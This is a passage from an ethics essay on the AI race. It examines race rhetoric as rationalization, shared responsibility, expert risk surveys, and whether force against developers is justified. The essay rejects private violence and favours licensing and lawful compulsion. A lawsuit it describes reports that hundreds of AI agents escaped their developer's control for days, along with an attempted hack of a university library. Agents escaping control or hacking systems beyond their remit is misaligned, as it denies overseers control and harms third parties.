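The doctors in *Re A* had a much stronger case. They had medical evidence that both twins were almost certain to die without the operation, and they did not stand to profit from being right. They also went to court before operating. A lab that believes its next model is the lesser evil could likewise present its evidence to a public authority with the power to refuse, and wait for an answer before training.

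## Race rhetoric as rationalization

A developer who wants to build an AI system regardless of what rivals do may cite China because it eases her conscience or persuades a senator. Self-serving bias also affects what people believe about their rivals. In related work, criminologists have studied how people excuse themselves for breaking rules they accept.

### Suspending a rule without rejecting it

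Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, argued that young offenders mostly accept society's rules but find reasons why a rule doesn't apply this time. Many sociologists in the 1950s thought instead that offenders had their own moral code, which reversed respectable values. Sykes and Matza replied that many offenders felt guilty, admired honest people and had firm views about whom one shouldn't rob. A technique of neutralization is a ready-made reason why a rule doesn't apply, and they described five.

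An offender who denies responsibility blames bad company or a slum upbringing. One who denies injury says he only borrowed the car. One who denies the victim claims that the victim deserved it, or barely thinks about a victim who is absent or unknown. An offender can also condemn his condemners, for example by calling the police corrupt. Or he can appeal to higher loyalties, as he might when he breaks the law to help a friend.

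Later researchers added many more neutralization techniques. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) credits Minor with adding the defence of necessity in 1981. Kaptein and van Helvoort's *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (2019) sorts 1,251 examples from earlier writing, including the "claim of normalcy" ("everyone else does it"). Another of its examples, "They would have done the same to us", is close to the appeal to rivals.

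The psychologist Albert Bandura described similar rationalizations as moral disengagement, a concept that *AI virtues* (2020) applies to people who work on AI. They can describe a harm as the means to a worthy end, give it a harmless name, spread responsibility across a large group, compare themselves with someone worse, or avoid learning about the consequences. A lab compares itself with someone worse when it measures its safeguards against those of its most careless competitor, though the comparison may be accurate.

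Sykes and Matza thought delinquents stretched defences the criminal law already recognises, including necessity and compulsion. Someone who says a rival forced her to race may be doing the same if she doesn't meet the conditions of either defence.

### Before the act or after it

Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes reviewed five decades of this research in 2005 and found that offenders commonly use neutralizations. Researchers still dispute whether neutralizations cause any offences. Sykes and Matza held that the neutralization comes before the offence and makes it possible. Critics suspect that it only comes afterwards, in which case it can soothe the offender but can't explain how the crime began. *Who Assuages Feelings of Guilt* (Ljubicic, 2018) considers this objection significant.

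Some evidence supports Sykes and Matza. The criminologist Robert Agnew found in 1994 that American teenagers who accepted justifications for violence were more likely to commit it later. Kaptein and van Helvoort describe laboratory experiments in which people cheated more when they could pass the cheating off as unintentional. But many researchers now think neutralizations do more to keep people offending than to start them offending. That would fit the AI industry, where labs face the same decision with every model. If a lab's leaders quiet their doubts after one release by finding a justification for it, they can use the same justification when they decide on the next.

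There is little evidence about AI workers. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) studied how computer science students in Canada and the United States explained their job choices. It classified 18% of respondents as morally disengaged, the largest share for any type of response. Some said that responsibility lay with managers or legislators. But a student who thinks legislators should deal with a problem may be right, and classifying that answer as disengagement assumes the student is wrong. Of those who had some ethical concern and had applied to a company involved in the activities in question, only 55% said the concern made them less likely to apply there.

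The words alone are also weak evidence of what the speaker thinks or feels. According to *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), AI models produced techniques of neutralization when researchers asked them to justify shortcuts. These excuses are so common in human writing that anyone can repeat them, whether or not they feel guilty.

### Matching the statements

The table pairs some prominent statements about the race with the techniques they most resemble. The quotation from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, comes from Arbel and Tokson (2026), *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. The remarks by David Sacks, the Palantir chief executive Alex Karp and the lobbyist Doug Kelly come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

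| Technique | Statement and occasion | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Bessent, rejecting a slowdown: "We can't pause" | He went on to give a reason, so he wasn't claiming to be helpless |
| Defence of necessity | Hegseth, ordering the military to adopt AI: the risks of delay "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" | A sound plea of necessity would also compare risks |
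| Everyone else does it | Sacks, defending the repeal of Biden's AI order: nobody had asked "whether China would do the same" | He was worried about losing ground, not saying that the conduct was normal |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | Karp, whose company sells AI to armed forces: "We have to dominate" | Sykes and Matza had friends and gangs in mind, not nations |
| Condemnation of the condemners | Kelly, on lawmakers who want more regulation: they are "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign | Foreign propaganda exists, and he may believe they have fallen for it |

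Sykes and Matza described the appeal to higher loyalties as putting a small group's claims ahead of the wider society's. Race rhetoric fits this description better than it seems to, because a nation, though large, is small compared with all of humanity, which would share the risk.

Denial of injury fits badly, because the developers who cause the most concern say openly that their systems could kill people. Nobody claims that the victims would deserve it, either. But Sykes and Matza also thought that people find it easier to harm a victim who is a "vague abstraction", and the eight billion people who might die in an AI accident are very abstract victims.

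Neutralization theory applies only to people who accept the rule they are breaking. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that AI's greatest risk is that "China wins global dominance". If he sees little danger in the technology itself, he has no moral objection to neutralize, though he may be wrong or arguing to benefit his investments. The theory fits developers who worry about that danger much better, though they are seldom the loudest promoters of the race.

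### Who promotes the race and what they gain

Critics of those promoters focus more on lobbying than on guilt. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned early on that talk of a race carries its own risks, beyond those of an actual race. Such talk could encourage developers to neglect safety, for example, or make conflict more likely. They accepted that it partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

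Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has since become more critical. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He thinks that almost everyone promoting its stronger forms is in the West, and that they increasingly use it to defend policies that favour AI companies. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argued that the real race to AGI is between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification".

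In a 2026 paper, he and three colleagues traced how technology companies have used the story. One of them wrote Transformer's article, which draws on that work and describes several kinds of benefit.

The most direct use of race rhetoric is to seek exemption from rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, because it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan and cited it in support of every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls fear of falling behind a powerful political argument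 against regulation, and describes similar pressure in Beijing.

Companies have also cited competition with China when seeking public money. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, which supplies AI to the military, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts in those years.

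Private investors can profit too. Shortly after Leopold Aschenbrenner published his case for a national race, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

The race story didn't necessarily produce these benefits. The Pentagon might have bought the same software without any speeches about China, and Aschenbrenner may have invested in his forecast because he believed it. The disagreement between Anthropic and Nvidia is more revealing. Anthropic wants strict limits on chip exports so that China can't win. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both may be sincere, but each defines winning in a way that suits its business.

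### What a motive can show

A convenient belief can still be true. A vaccine maker profits from warning of an epidemic, but the warning may be correct. Transformer accepts that some people who promote the race are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Sykes and Matza were similarly interested in the function of delinquents' excuses rather than their validity. A boy who calls the police corrupt may be using a technique of neutralization even if the police in his town are corrupt.

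A speaker's motive doesn't refute an argument whose premises other people can check. If a lab says that China has a certain number of chips, we can count them. The motive matters more when the speaker asks us to take her word for something. Much of the case for racing rests on such claims, such as a lab's assurance that it is more careful than its rivals. We should heavily discount a claim like this when the only person who can vouch for it also gains from it.

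Showing that a lab has a self-serving motive for citing competition doesn't show that the pressure is unreal. Arbel and Tokson write that a race may give labs that neglect safety either real pressure or "a convenient alibi". The same lab could have both, since its fear of a rival might be well founded even if its leaders mostly mention it in front of regulators.

### Suspicion of the plea to slow down

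People who call for caution also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic. When Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, several critics treated his plea as self-interested, much as others had treated talk of a race.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believed that Amodei meant what he wrote but thought that all the proposals benefited Anthropic, which was ahead at the time and had already adopted the testing it wanted the government to require of everyone. Karpf also expected Anthropic to revise the proposals if they ever got in its way.

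The Global Times alleged that Amodei had an "ulterior motive" of keeping market dominance. It noted that his essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. One Chinese analyst suggested that talk of responsibility could disguise slower growth in revenue. Another said that the cost of testing and audits would hold back smaller competitors more than the leaders. David Sacks likewise told the labs to stop pretending that their motive was purely altruistic.

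These critics aren't neutral either. The Global Times belongs to a state whose companies would gain if American labs lost their lead, and Transformer lists Sacks as an investor in several technology companies, including xAI. Some of their points are still good. For example, buying more computing power while calling for a slowdown looks inconsistent, although a company might need the computers to serve customers or study safety.

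If executives are self-interested both when they want to speed up and when they want to slow down, we can't use their self-interest to decide which course is right, but it is a reason to examine both proposals closely. For instance, Amodei supports exempting smaller companies from some rules, which counts against the charge that he only wants to keep them out.

### Telling a reason from a rationalization

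A reason that really motivates someone usually shows in what else they say and do. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", which is a useful example because there is a public record to compare it with.

If the remark states Bessent's reason, evidence should be able to change his mind. He made a forecast about China, so he should be able to describe a Chinese offer that would do so. He hasn't publicly described one, and his government hasn't offered a mutual pause that would test the forecast. The dialogue he announced in November could supply some evidence. Other advocates of racing have done worse. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI, on what Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called "threadbare evidence". Anthropic claimed the right to respond to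 careless rivals, but it at least admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

A speaker who gives this reason should also accept it from her rivals. Suppose a Chinese minister said that China couldn't pause because the Americans wouldn't. He would have better evidence than Bessent, since President Trump has publicly refused to slow down. If Bessent thinks the minister still has a choice, then Bessent has one too.

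Someone who believes a claim should also accept its unwelcome implications. Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, yet the administration he serves has let Nvidia sell advanced chips there. Sacks argues that China will build better chips of its own if it can't buy American ones. He may be right, but selling the chips is a large risk for anyone who thinks that nothing else matters. *China won't win the AI race*, a forum post, says that one can construct a sloppy argument for racing when nobody will coordinate, but that people who make it should find racing "tremendously regretful" and try to escape it. Bessent expressed no regret, though he deserves some credit for the talks.

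Finally, it matters whether anyone gave the reason before the decision. American officials had worried about Chinese AI since 2017, so Bessent didn't invent the fear. But his administration's choice to favour speed dates back at least to July 2024, when Republicans promised in their platform to repeal Biden's order on AI, which required safety reports from developers. They complained that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and didn't mention China in that passage. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then said that R1 showed Trump had been right. R1 may have confirmed an existing fear, but it can't have been the reason for a promise made six months earlier.

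Bessent's remark therefore does badly on consistency and costs, and is mixed on evidence and timing. China might still refuse to pause, but his remark gives us very little reason to think it would.

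## Responsibility shared across the race

Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe and the survivors hold an inquiry. The lab that built the system says its rivals forced it to move quickly, and the rivals say the same about the lab. The engineers were carrying out the company's plans, the investors only supplied money, and the officials who could have stepped in believed another country would have gone ahead anyway. If all these excuses are valid, nobody is to blame for one of the worst things people have ever done.

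Even if every lab in the race has a partial excuse, each is still partly to blame. Adding more participants doesn't reduce each one's blame either. If three people push a stranger's car off a cliff, each is to blame for wrecking the car, not just for a third of it. If blame were divided among the participants, a lab could make itself less guilty by persuading more companies to race.

The inquiry could still struggle to work out who did what. It might also find that some people who kept the race going did nothing blameworthy, and would then need another way to decide what they owed.

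### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the first difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government policy, in so many ways, that it can be hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what she contributed, and by whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected simply blaming whoever is in charge, which can be unfair because she may have had little control over what her subordinates did. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the official who objected like the official who pushed the policy through.

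A frontier lab has the same problem. Researchers choose the training method, a safety team tests the model, the finance department sets the date by which the company needs more revenue, and the board approves the plan. Together they may settle on a faster pace than any of them would choose alone. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that responsibility also becomes diffuse for systemic risks, which arise unintentionally from how AI interacts with economies and institutions.

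Far fewer people share responsibility at the top of the industry. Only six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, and one of them makes chips. The problem of many hands gives a junior engineer, whose contribution is hard to separate from her colleagues', a stronger excuse than it gives the chief executive who approves the training run.

### Blame and the duty to change things

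In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young asked what people owe when they help sustain an injustice without being at fault. Her example was the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines through an importer, who dealt with an exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, who used many small factories, some of which passed work on to people sewing at home. Sweatshop workers are often as young as 13 or 14, and in busy seasons they work ten to sixteen hours a day. A factory owner can say she can't afford better conditions because her competitors would undercut her. The exporters who press her for low prices are themselves under pressure from the big brands.

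Young called the usual response to a wrong the liability model. We look for particular people who caused the harm voluntarily and with adequate knowledge, and we blame or punish them. She thought this was right for a factory manager who hires thugs to beat workers. But convicting the manager leaves the pressure in place, and when one sweatshop closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere.

Her social connection model extends responsibility to people the liability model leaves out, including shoppers. Everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, even if they followed the normal rules. This responsibility is mainly about the future. People can meet it only by acting together, since one shopper who stops buying clothes won't improve conditions in any factory.

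AI development partly fits this description. Hiring researchers, raising money and launching products are all normal business, but together they produce a pace that several of the companies' own leaders call unsafe. However, lab leaders have written at length about the dangers of AI, whereas most shoppers have no idea who made their shirts. A lab's staff could also die in the same catastrophe as everyone else, while a clothing brand's executives don't have to work in the sweatshops.

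### Who could ease the pressure

People can share a responsibility without having equal amounts of it. In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr (2020) sets out four measures that Young later proposed for working out what each person should do. Power is influence over the process. Privilege is the benefit a person gets from it, which usually means she can bear some change. Interest is her stake in putting things right, and collective ability is how easily she can act with others. The table applies these measures to six people in the AI race.

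| Position | Standing on the four measures | What she could do to ease the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a lab | Great power and privilege, and as much interest in survival as anyone | Delay a model, and support rules that would bind her own lab |
| Engineer | Little power alone and high pay, but able to organise with colleagues | Join others in refusing rushed work and reporting it |
| Investor | Power when a lab needs money, and a large gain if it wins | Accept later returns, and make funding depend on safety tests |
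| Head of a chip maker | Great power, because labs have few other suppliers, and profits from every side | Sell only to labs that accept outside checks, and design chips that help to verify a slowdown |
| Official | Power over every lab in her country at once | Set limits for all of them, and offer terms to other countries |
| Customer | Little power alone, but an interest in survival that she shares with millions of others | Prefer labs that publish outside test results, and vote for limits |

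Unlike most of the others, the official can remove the reason to hurry. If one investor insists on safety tests, the lab can look for another who doesn't, and a careful chief executive may lose customers to a careless one. But no lab loses its place under a limit that applies to every lab. Young describes the same argument for labour standards, which stop unscrupulous employers from underselling decent ones. She thought the US government had no excuse for failing to enforce such standards, but that some poorer countries had a partial one because they badly need investment and can't pay for enough inspectors. By that reasoning, a small country that hosts data centres can cite pressure as an excuse more convincingly than the United States or China.

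Customers also differ in how much influence they have over labs. No lab will notice if one student cancels her subscription, but a bank or a government department could refuse to buy any model that outsiders had not tested.

Gunnemyr doubts that taking part in a process is what makes people responsible for changing it. Activists who oppose the trade in rhino horn presumably don't buy any, yet they may be right to think they should do something about it. And a garment worker who would lose her livelihood by speaking out may have no duty to do so. On this view, people who take part in a process have some responsibility unless they have an excuse, but people who are able to help may have some too, even if they don't take part.

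This seems right for AI. A computer scientist who has never worked for a lab may know how to check whether a data centre has stopped training a model, and that gives her a reason to help. An engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on her employer can reasonably let colleagues with less to lose protest first.

### A survey of experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, a method in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries answered questions about 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to build AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

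The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise on competitive dynamics. Each divided 100 points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Competitive dynamics had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the joint highest, alongside AI's dangerous capabilities and its use in weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if governments and companies carried on as usual, and at about 7% if both made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks of AI.

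The 16.6% includes catastrophes far short of human extinction, since either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted. People who choose to specialise in a danger may also tend to overestimate it. The drop to 7% is more relevant to the labs' excuse, because it suggests that people who study the race don't regard it as beyond human control. They thought fairly ordinary measures could remove more than half of the chance of catastrophe. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those measures vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different ones.

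The experts also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI on nearly all of the 24 risks, and for governments, regulators and standards bodies on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly had ratings of 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. Only nine of the experts said they worked at a frontier AI company, so these ratings mostly reflect how outsiders see the labs.

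Suppliers of computing power and data had comparatively low ratings for responsibility. This seems too generous to chip makers, who can slow down many labs at once, though it may be fair to companies that only supply data.

Saeri and colleagues asked a single question that combined whether an actor should deal with a risk, whether it could, and whether it contributed to the harm, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean the actor is to blame. Governments may have scored highly mainly because they can pass laws. The researchers also worry that the two groups rated most responsible could fail together, since competitive pressure tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules. Nobody may then hold the responsibility that many people share, which the researchers call an "accountability sink".

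### Letting powerful people off

Calling the race a structure can obscure the labs' part in creating it. A lab head who says that incentives made her hurry leaves out her own contribution to those incentives through her lab's releases, fundraising and lobbying. One expert in the Delphi study wrote that AI companies that lobby to undermine regulation should count as "far more responsible" than they otherwise would. A frontier lab has a good deal of influence over the rules for AI, unlike a shopper, who can't rewrite the rules of the clothing trade.

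Young avoided dwelling on blame because she wanted people to work together. People who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to accuse, which is easy when others did contribute. Her approach may be the best one for millions of shoppers, but it is less convincing for a handful of executives, who may be relieved to hear that everybody shares the responsibility. The paper *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* raises a similar objection, arguing that her model leads us to play down how far American voters were collectively to blame for continuing the Iraq war when they re-elected George W. Bush.

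In her foreword to Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum criticised the refusal to blame. Gunnemyr reports her argument that someone who puts off a responsibility of this kind for too long may be to blame for the delay. Young let people decide how to meet their responsibility, and Gunnemyr adds that they may also have some freedom over when. For instance, a parent should make sure her children learn to swim, but she can largely choose how and when. But if she keeps postponing the lessons until a child falls into a river, it would be strange to tell her only that she should book lessons now, and not blame her for the delay.

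This criticism applies most strongly to powerful people, because they have had the most chances to act. A customer who ignores the AI race for three years has probably missed few opportunities to affect it, while an official with authority over every lab in the country may have missed dozens.

Gunnemyr points out that Young could accept Nussbaum's criticism without changing much, because her main claim was that the responsibility doesn't originate in blame. A person can acquire it innocently and still be to blame later for neglecting it. Young also never wanted to replace the liability model, which she thought a legal system needs. The two kinds of responsibility can therefore apply to the same person. A lab head who trained a model too fast may be to blame for that and also have a duty to help change the conditions that tempted her. Someone whose pension fund owns a few AI shares may be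 blameless and still have a small duty to help.

Meeting one of these responsibilities doesn't cancel the other. A lab head who campaigns for a law against racing still needs a justification for racing in the meantime, just as campaigning for lower speed limits doesn't excuse speeding.

### The price of pleading pressure

Someone who says the race forced her to go too fast is admitting that the race does harm and that she takes part in it, and implying that she would rather it were different. After that she can't claim ignorance. If she does nothing, she will face the same pressure with her next model, and some of it will be her own fault because she had a chance to reduce it.

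So anyone who pleads competitive pressure takes on a duty to help change the structure she blames. By Young's four measures, that duty is large for the head of a lab and very small for a customer. She doesn't have to succeed, since no lab can secure a general slowdown alone, but she must make an effort that matches her power and must not obstruct others who are trying. An executive who blames competition for her lab's pace, and then pays lobbyists to defeat a limit on all the competitors, is protecting the pressure she uses as her excuse.

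Governments have the same obligation. When Scott Bessent said the United States can't pause because China won't, he took on a duty to find out what China would accept.

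## Whether those endangered may stop developers by force

If the people who sustain the AI race don't change it, the people it endangers may ask what they can do to stop it. Private violence against AI developers would be wrong, even if their work is as dangerous as David Krueger, an AI researcher and campaigner, thinks it is. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* quotes him as saying that the companies have "put a gun to all of our heads". Most of us think people may use force against someone who does that, but Krueger rightly called for non-violent action. Governments, unlike private individuals, can compel a lab to stop without hurting anyone.

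### Who loses protection against force

Someone is liable to defensive harm if using force to stop the threat she poses would not wrong her. Oliver (2018), in *Liability and Culpability*, observes that it is normally wrong to kill five people to save one, but that we may kill five would-be murderers if that is the only way to save their victim. The five have changed what others may do to them by choosing to attack.

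On most views, a person who acts with justification is not liable to defensive force. If the camper has to burn a field to save the town, the farmer may not attack him to save the crop. Some philosophers make an exception for innocent people whom a justified act would injure or kill, since they have done nothing to lose their right to resist. A person who is merely excused may still be liable. The getaway driver is not to blame for driving, but a pedestrian in her path may defend himself. A lab that pleads "we had no choice" as an excuse therefore has less protection against interference than one that shows racing is the lesser evil.

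Jeff McMahan, a philosopher best known for his work on killing in war, holds that a person is liable if an act of hers that had no objective justification makes her morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, even if she is not to blame. His example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. He considers her liable because she chose to drive knowing that cars sometimes go out of control.

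Jonathan Quong disagrees about the driver. His test is whether her act would have been permissible, on the evidence she had, if everyone it might harm had kept their ordinary rights. Careful driving passes this test, so she is not liable. On Quong's view, John, who was about to shoot his wife because he mistook her for a burglar, is liable, because shooting her would have been permissible only if she had lost her right not to be shot.

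McMahan and Quong would probably disagree about a developer who reasonably but wrongly judges her model safe, as they do about the careful driver. They have less to disagree about if she is racing, because she is then moving at a pace she herself thinks unsafe. Unless she can show that racing is the lesser evil, she is treating other people as if they had no right not to be put at risk.

Duress doesn't remove liability on either view. Suppose a gangster will kill a man's child unless the man kills a stranger. We would blame the father much less than a hired killer, but the stranger may still fight back. On Quong's view, the father's fear doesn't change the stranger's rights. On McMahan's, it reduces the father's responsibility without eliminating it, so the stranger should perhaps accept some injury rather than kill him. A lab leader who fears losing her company has far less of an excuse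 than the father, so her fear reduces her responsibility very little.

Oliver treats liability as a reason to give less weight to harm that falls on the liable person. Whether anyone may use force against her still depends on several other conditions.

### Why private violence is wrong

Defensive force is justified only when it is necessary, and violence against developers is not necessary because people can sue, vote, lobby and protest. Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, said in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about the risks of superintelligence, and that they are often very concerned. Campaigners can hardly have exhausted their lawful options if many people in Congress haven't heard the argument.

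To be justified, force must also have a reasonable prospect of success. An attack on one company would leave its competitors to fill at least part of the gap. It would also give labs a reason to work more secretly and would discredit the people asking for limits.

Proportionality also requires the harm to be in keeping with the threat and with each victim's responsibility for it. A lab's staff includes people who design training runs, safety testers and cooks. Some joined to make the technology safer, and some may be arguing for a delay. Violence against a company's staff would ignore these differences. Dennis Thompson thought that blaming a whole organisation ignores them too, but violence would have much worse consequences. It could also injure passers-by.

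A defender also needs good grounds for believing in the threat. Informed people disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and whether a particular lab raises or lowers the risk, so a person who is sure enough to hurt someone over this is claiming to know what experts don't.

Finally, anyone who used violence against developers would be the judge in her own cause, which is what Coleridge objected to in Dudley's case. Someone who believes that AI will soon cure her daughter's fatal illness could believe just as sincerely that people who campaign for a pause are condemning her daughter to death. If sincere belief justified force against developers, it would also justify force against those campaigners.

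A defender of violence would probably appeal to the stakes and to the government's refusal to act. By the earlier arithmetic, a lab that raises the risk of human extinction by one percentage point is answerable for 82 million expected deaths, which seems to make almost any response proportionate. If the police refused to stop a man about to poison a reservoir, bystanders could stop him themselves. John Locke thought that people recover the right to defend themselves when they have no judge to appeal to. The defender could argue that this is the case with AI, since President Trump has called the warnings about it a hoax.

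But the bystanders' case differs from AI development in three ways. They can see what the man is doing, they have no time for anything else, and stopping him ends the danger. The figure of 82 million rests on a disputed probability, and anyone with a frightening enough forecast can produce a number that large. It also doesn't show that an attack would reduce the danger, and an attack could easily increase it. When a government rejects a policy, the policy's supporters still have a judge to appeal to, and losing even a very important political argument doesn't give them the right to use force. Courts and legislatures are still open, and Trump himself was signing AI safety agreements within weeks of his remark.

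### Compulsion by the state

Court orders and licensing rules are also backed by force, since officials can fine or arrest people who ignore them. But a government doesn't have to show that a lab's leaders are liable to defensive harm before stopping them. It may quarantine a traveller who caught a disease through no fault of her own, and it may fine a skilled driver who could have exceeded the speed limit safely. So a lab with a good excuse, or even a plausible case that racing is the lesser evil, may still have to obey an order to stop.

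One way to get such an order is to ask a court for an injunction. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want a freeze on frontier AI because of the risks of cyberattack and catastrophe (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the escape of hundreds of OpenAI's agents in July, which the company took days to discover. It then lists other incidents, such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library. Starting with incidents is sensible because a court can examine past events more easily than a forecast of extinction.

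The nonprofits may still find it hard to win. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical about suing to prevent an AI disaster. Courts can act to prevent a harm, but they usually want strong evidence that it is coming. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper maker asked an English court to stop a chemical manufacturer from piling waste beside the river upstream. The judge refused because the paper maker had not proved that the danger was imminent, but left him free to sue again if it became so. Letting him sue later was fair to the paper maker, but nobody could sue after the worst kind of AI catastrophe.

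Licensing deals with this problem better because the developer must show that a model is safe enough before going ahead, whereas an opponent who seeks an injunction must show that it is dangerous. Regulators already treat new medicines and nuclear power stations this way. Leahy wants governments to go further and make creating superintelligence a crime, like building a nuclear bomb. A criminal ban would be clearer than a licence if everyone agreed on what counted as superintelligence, but a licensing authority can adjust its thresholds as it learns more.

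The United States has stopped a lab once, with an export-control order that kept Anthropic's two most advanced models withdrawn from 12 June to 1 July 2026. A June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare argued that the government was running a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models.

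The export-control order achieved without violence what no private attacker could have, but it is a poor model for regulation. A lab can't prepare to meet a standard that officials keep secret, and the public can't tell whether those officials are protecting them or pursuing some other aim. The order also applied to only one company, so it gave that company's rivals no reason to slow down.

A legitimate authority can avoid these faults. It can demand evidence from every lab, including evidence no outsider could get, and set one limit for all of them. It can publish its reasons, so that a court can overturn a mistaken order and voters can remove the officials who made it. People who disagree about the size of the danger can still accept a decision reached this way, because they had a say in it and may be able to reverse it. They have no such reason to accept the decision of a stranger acting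 on her own forecast.

A government may also use its authority badly, for instance because it wants to win the race itself. Citizens can respond by going to court, voting or supporting legislators who would impose limits. A lab that thinks an order to stop is mistaken should likewise comply while it appeals.

### Protesters who plead necessity

Some people break the law without violence to draw attention to the danger. John Rawls described civil disobedience as openly breaking the law, without violence, to change a law or policy, while accepting the legal consequences. Most of the objections to violence don't apply to civil disobedience. Protesters who sit in a doorway leave the decision to the public, and they can succeed by persuading people even if other labs carry on.

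People who try to stop developers may commit a crime, and some plead necessity. Climate protesters have had mixed results with this plea and others like it. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged a power station chimney at Kingsnorth. The activists relied on a related defence, which allowed people to damage property to protect other property. In 2018 a Boston judge accepted necessity from 13 people who had obstructed a gas pipeline, although prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions. In Washington State, an appeals court ordered a new trial in 2019 for a man who had interrupted an oil pipeline, because the jury should have heard his necessity plea. Two years later the state's Supreme Court refused the defence to a minister who had blocked trains, holding that he had lawful alternatives.

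California's courts have recently been strict about the necessity defense. Simpson, in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, describes an April 2026 ruling about activists who entered two poultry farms to rescue animals. Their leader had taken legal advice, hired a vet and helped to train groups of volunteers well in advance. The court thought this planning undermined his claim of an emergency, and it noted that there was no evidence he had used an official procedure for reporting cruelty. But it overturned two of his convictions because the jury should have considered whether he honestly believed that necessity made the trespass legal.

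Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, faced a California jury soon afterwards. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, members of the group Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters on 22 February 2025 and sat down in front of it. The police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused.

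Kaufmyn planned to plead necessity, and her lawyer subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify about the dangers of AI, but the court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as her expert witness. In June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four charges. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) reports that the jurors were not persuaded that her fears justified breaking the law. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that, according to her lawyer, the judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business over free speech concerns. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven. She is thought to be the first person jailed for protesting against the development of AI.

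Her plea would have been hard to win in most courts. She could have protested legally a few feet away, and chaining one door for part of a day was unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. Necessity also requires a specific harm that the crime would avert, but in an interview from jail she gave additional reasons as varied as surveillance, job losses and the war in Gaza. Her moral case was better than her legal one, since she did little damage and had said beforehand that she would accept the consequences.

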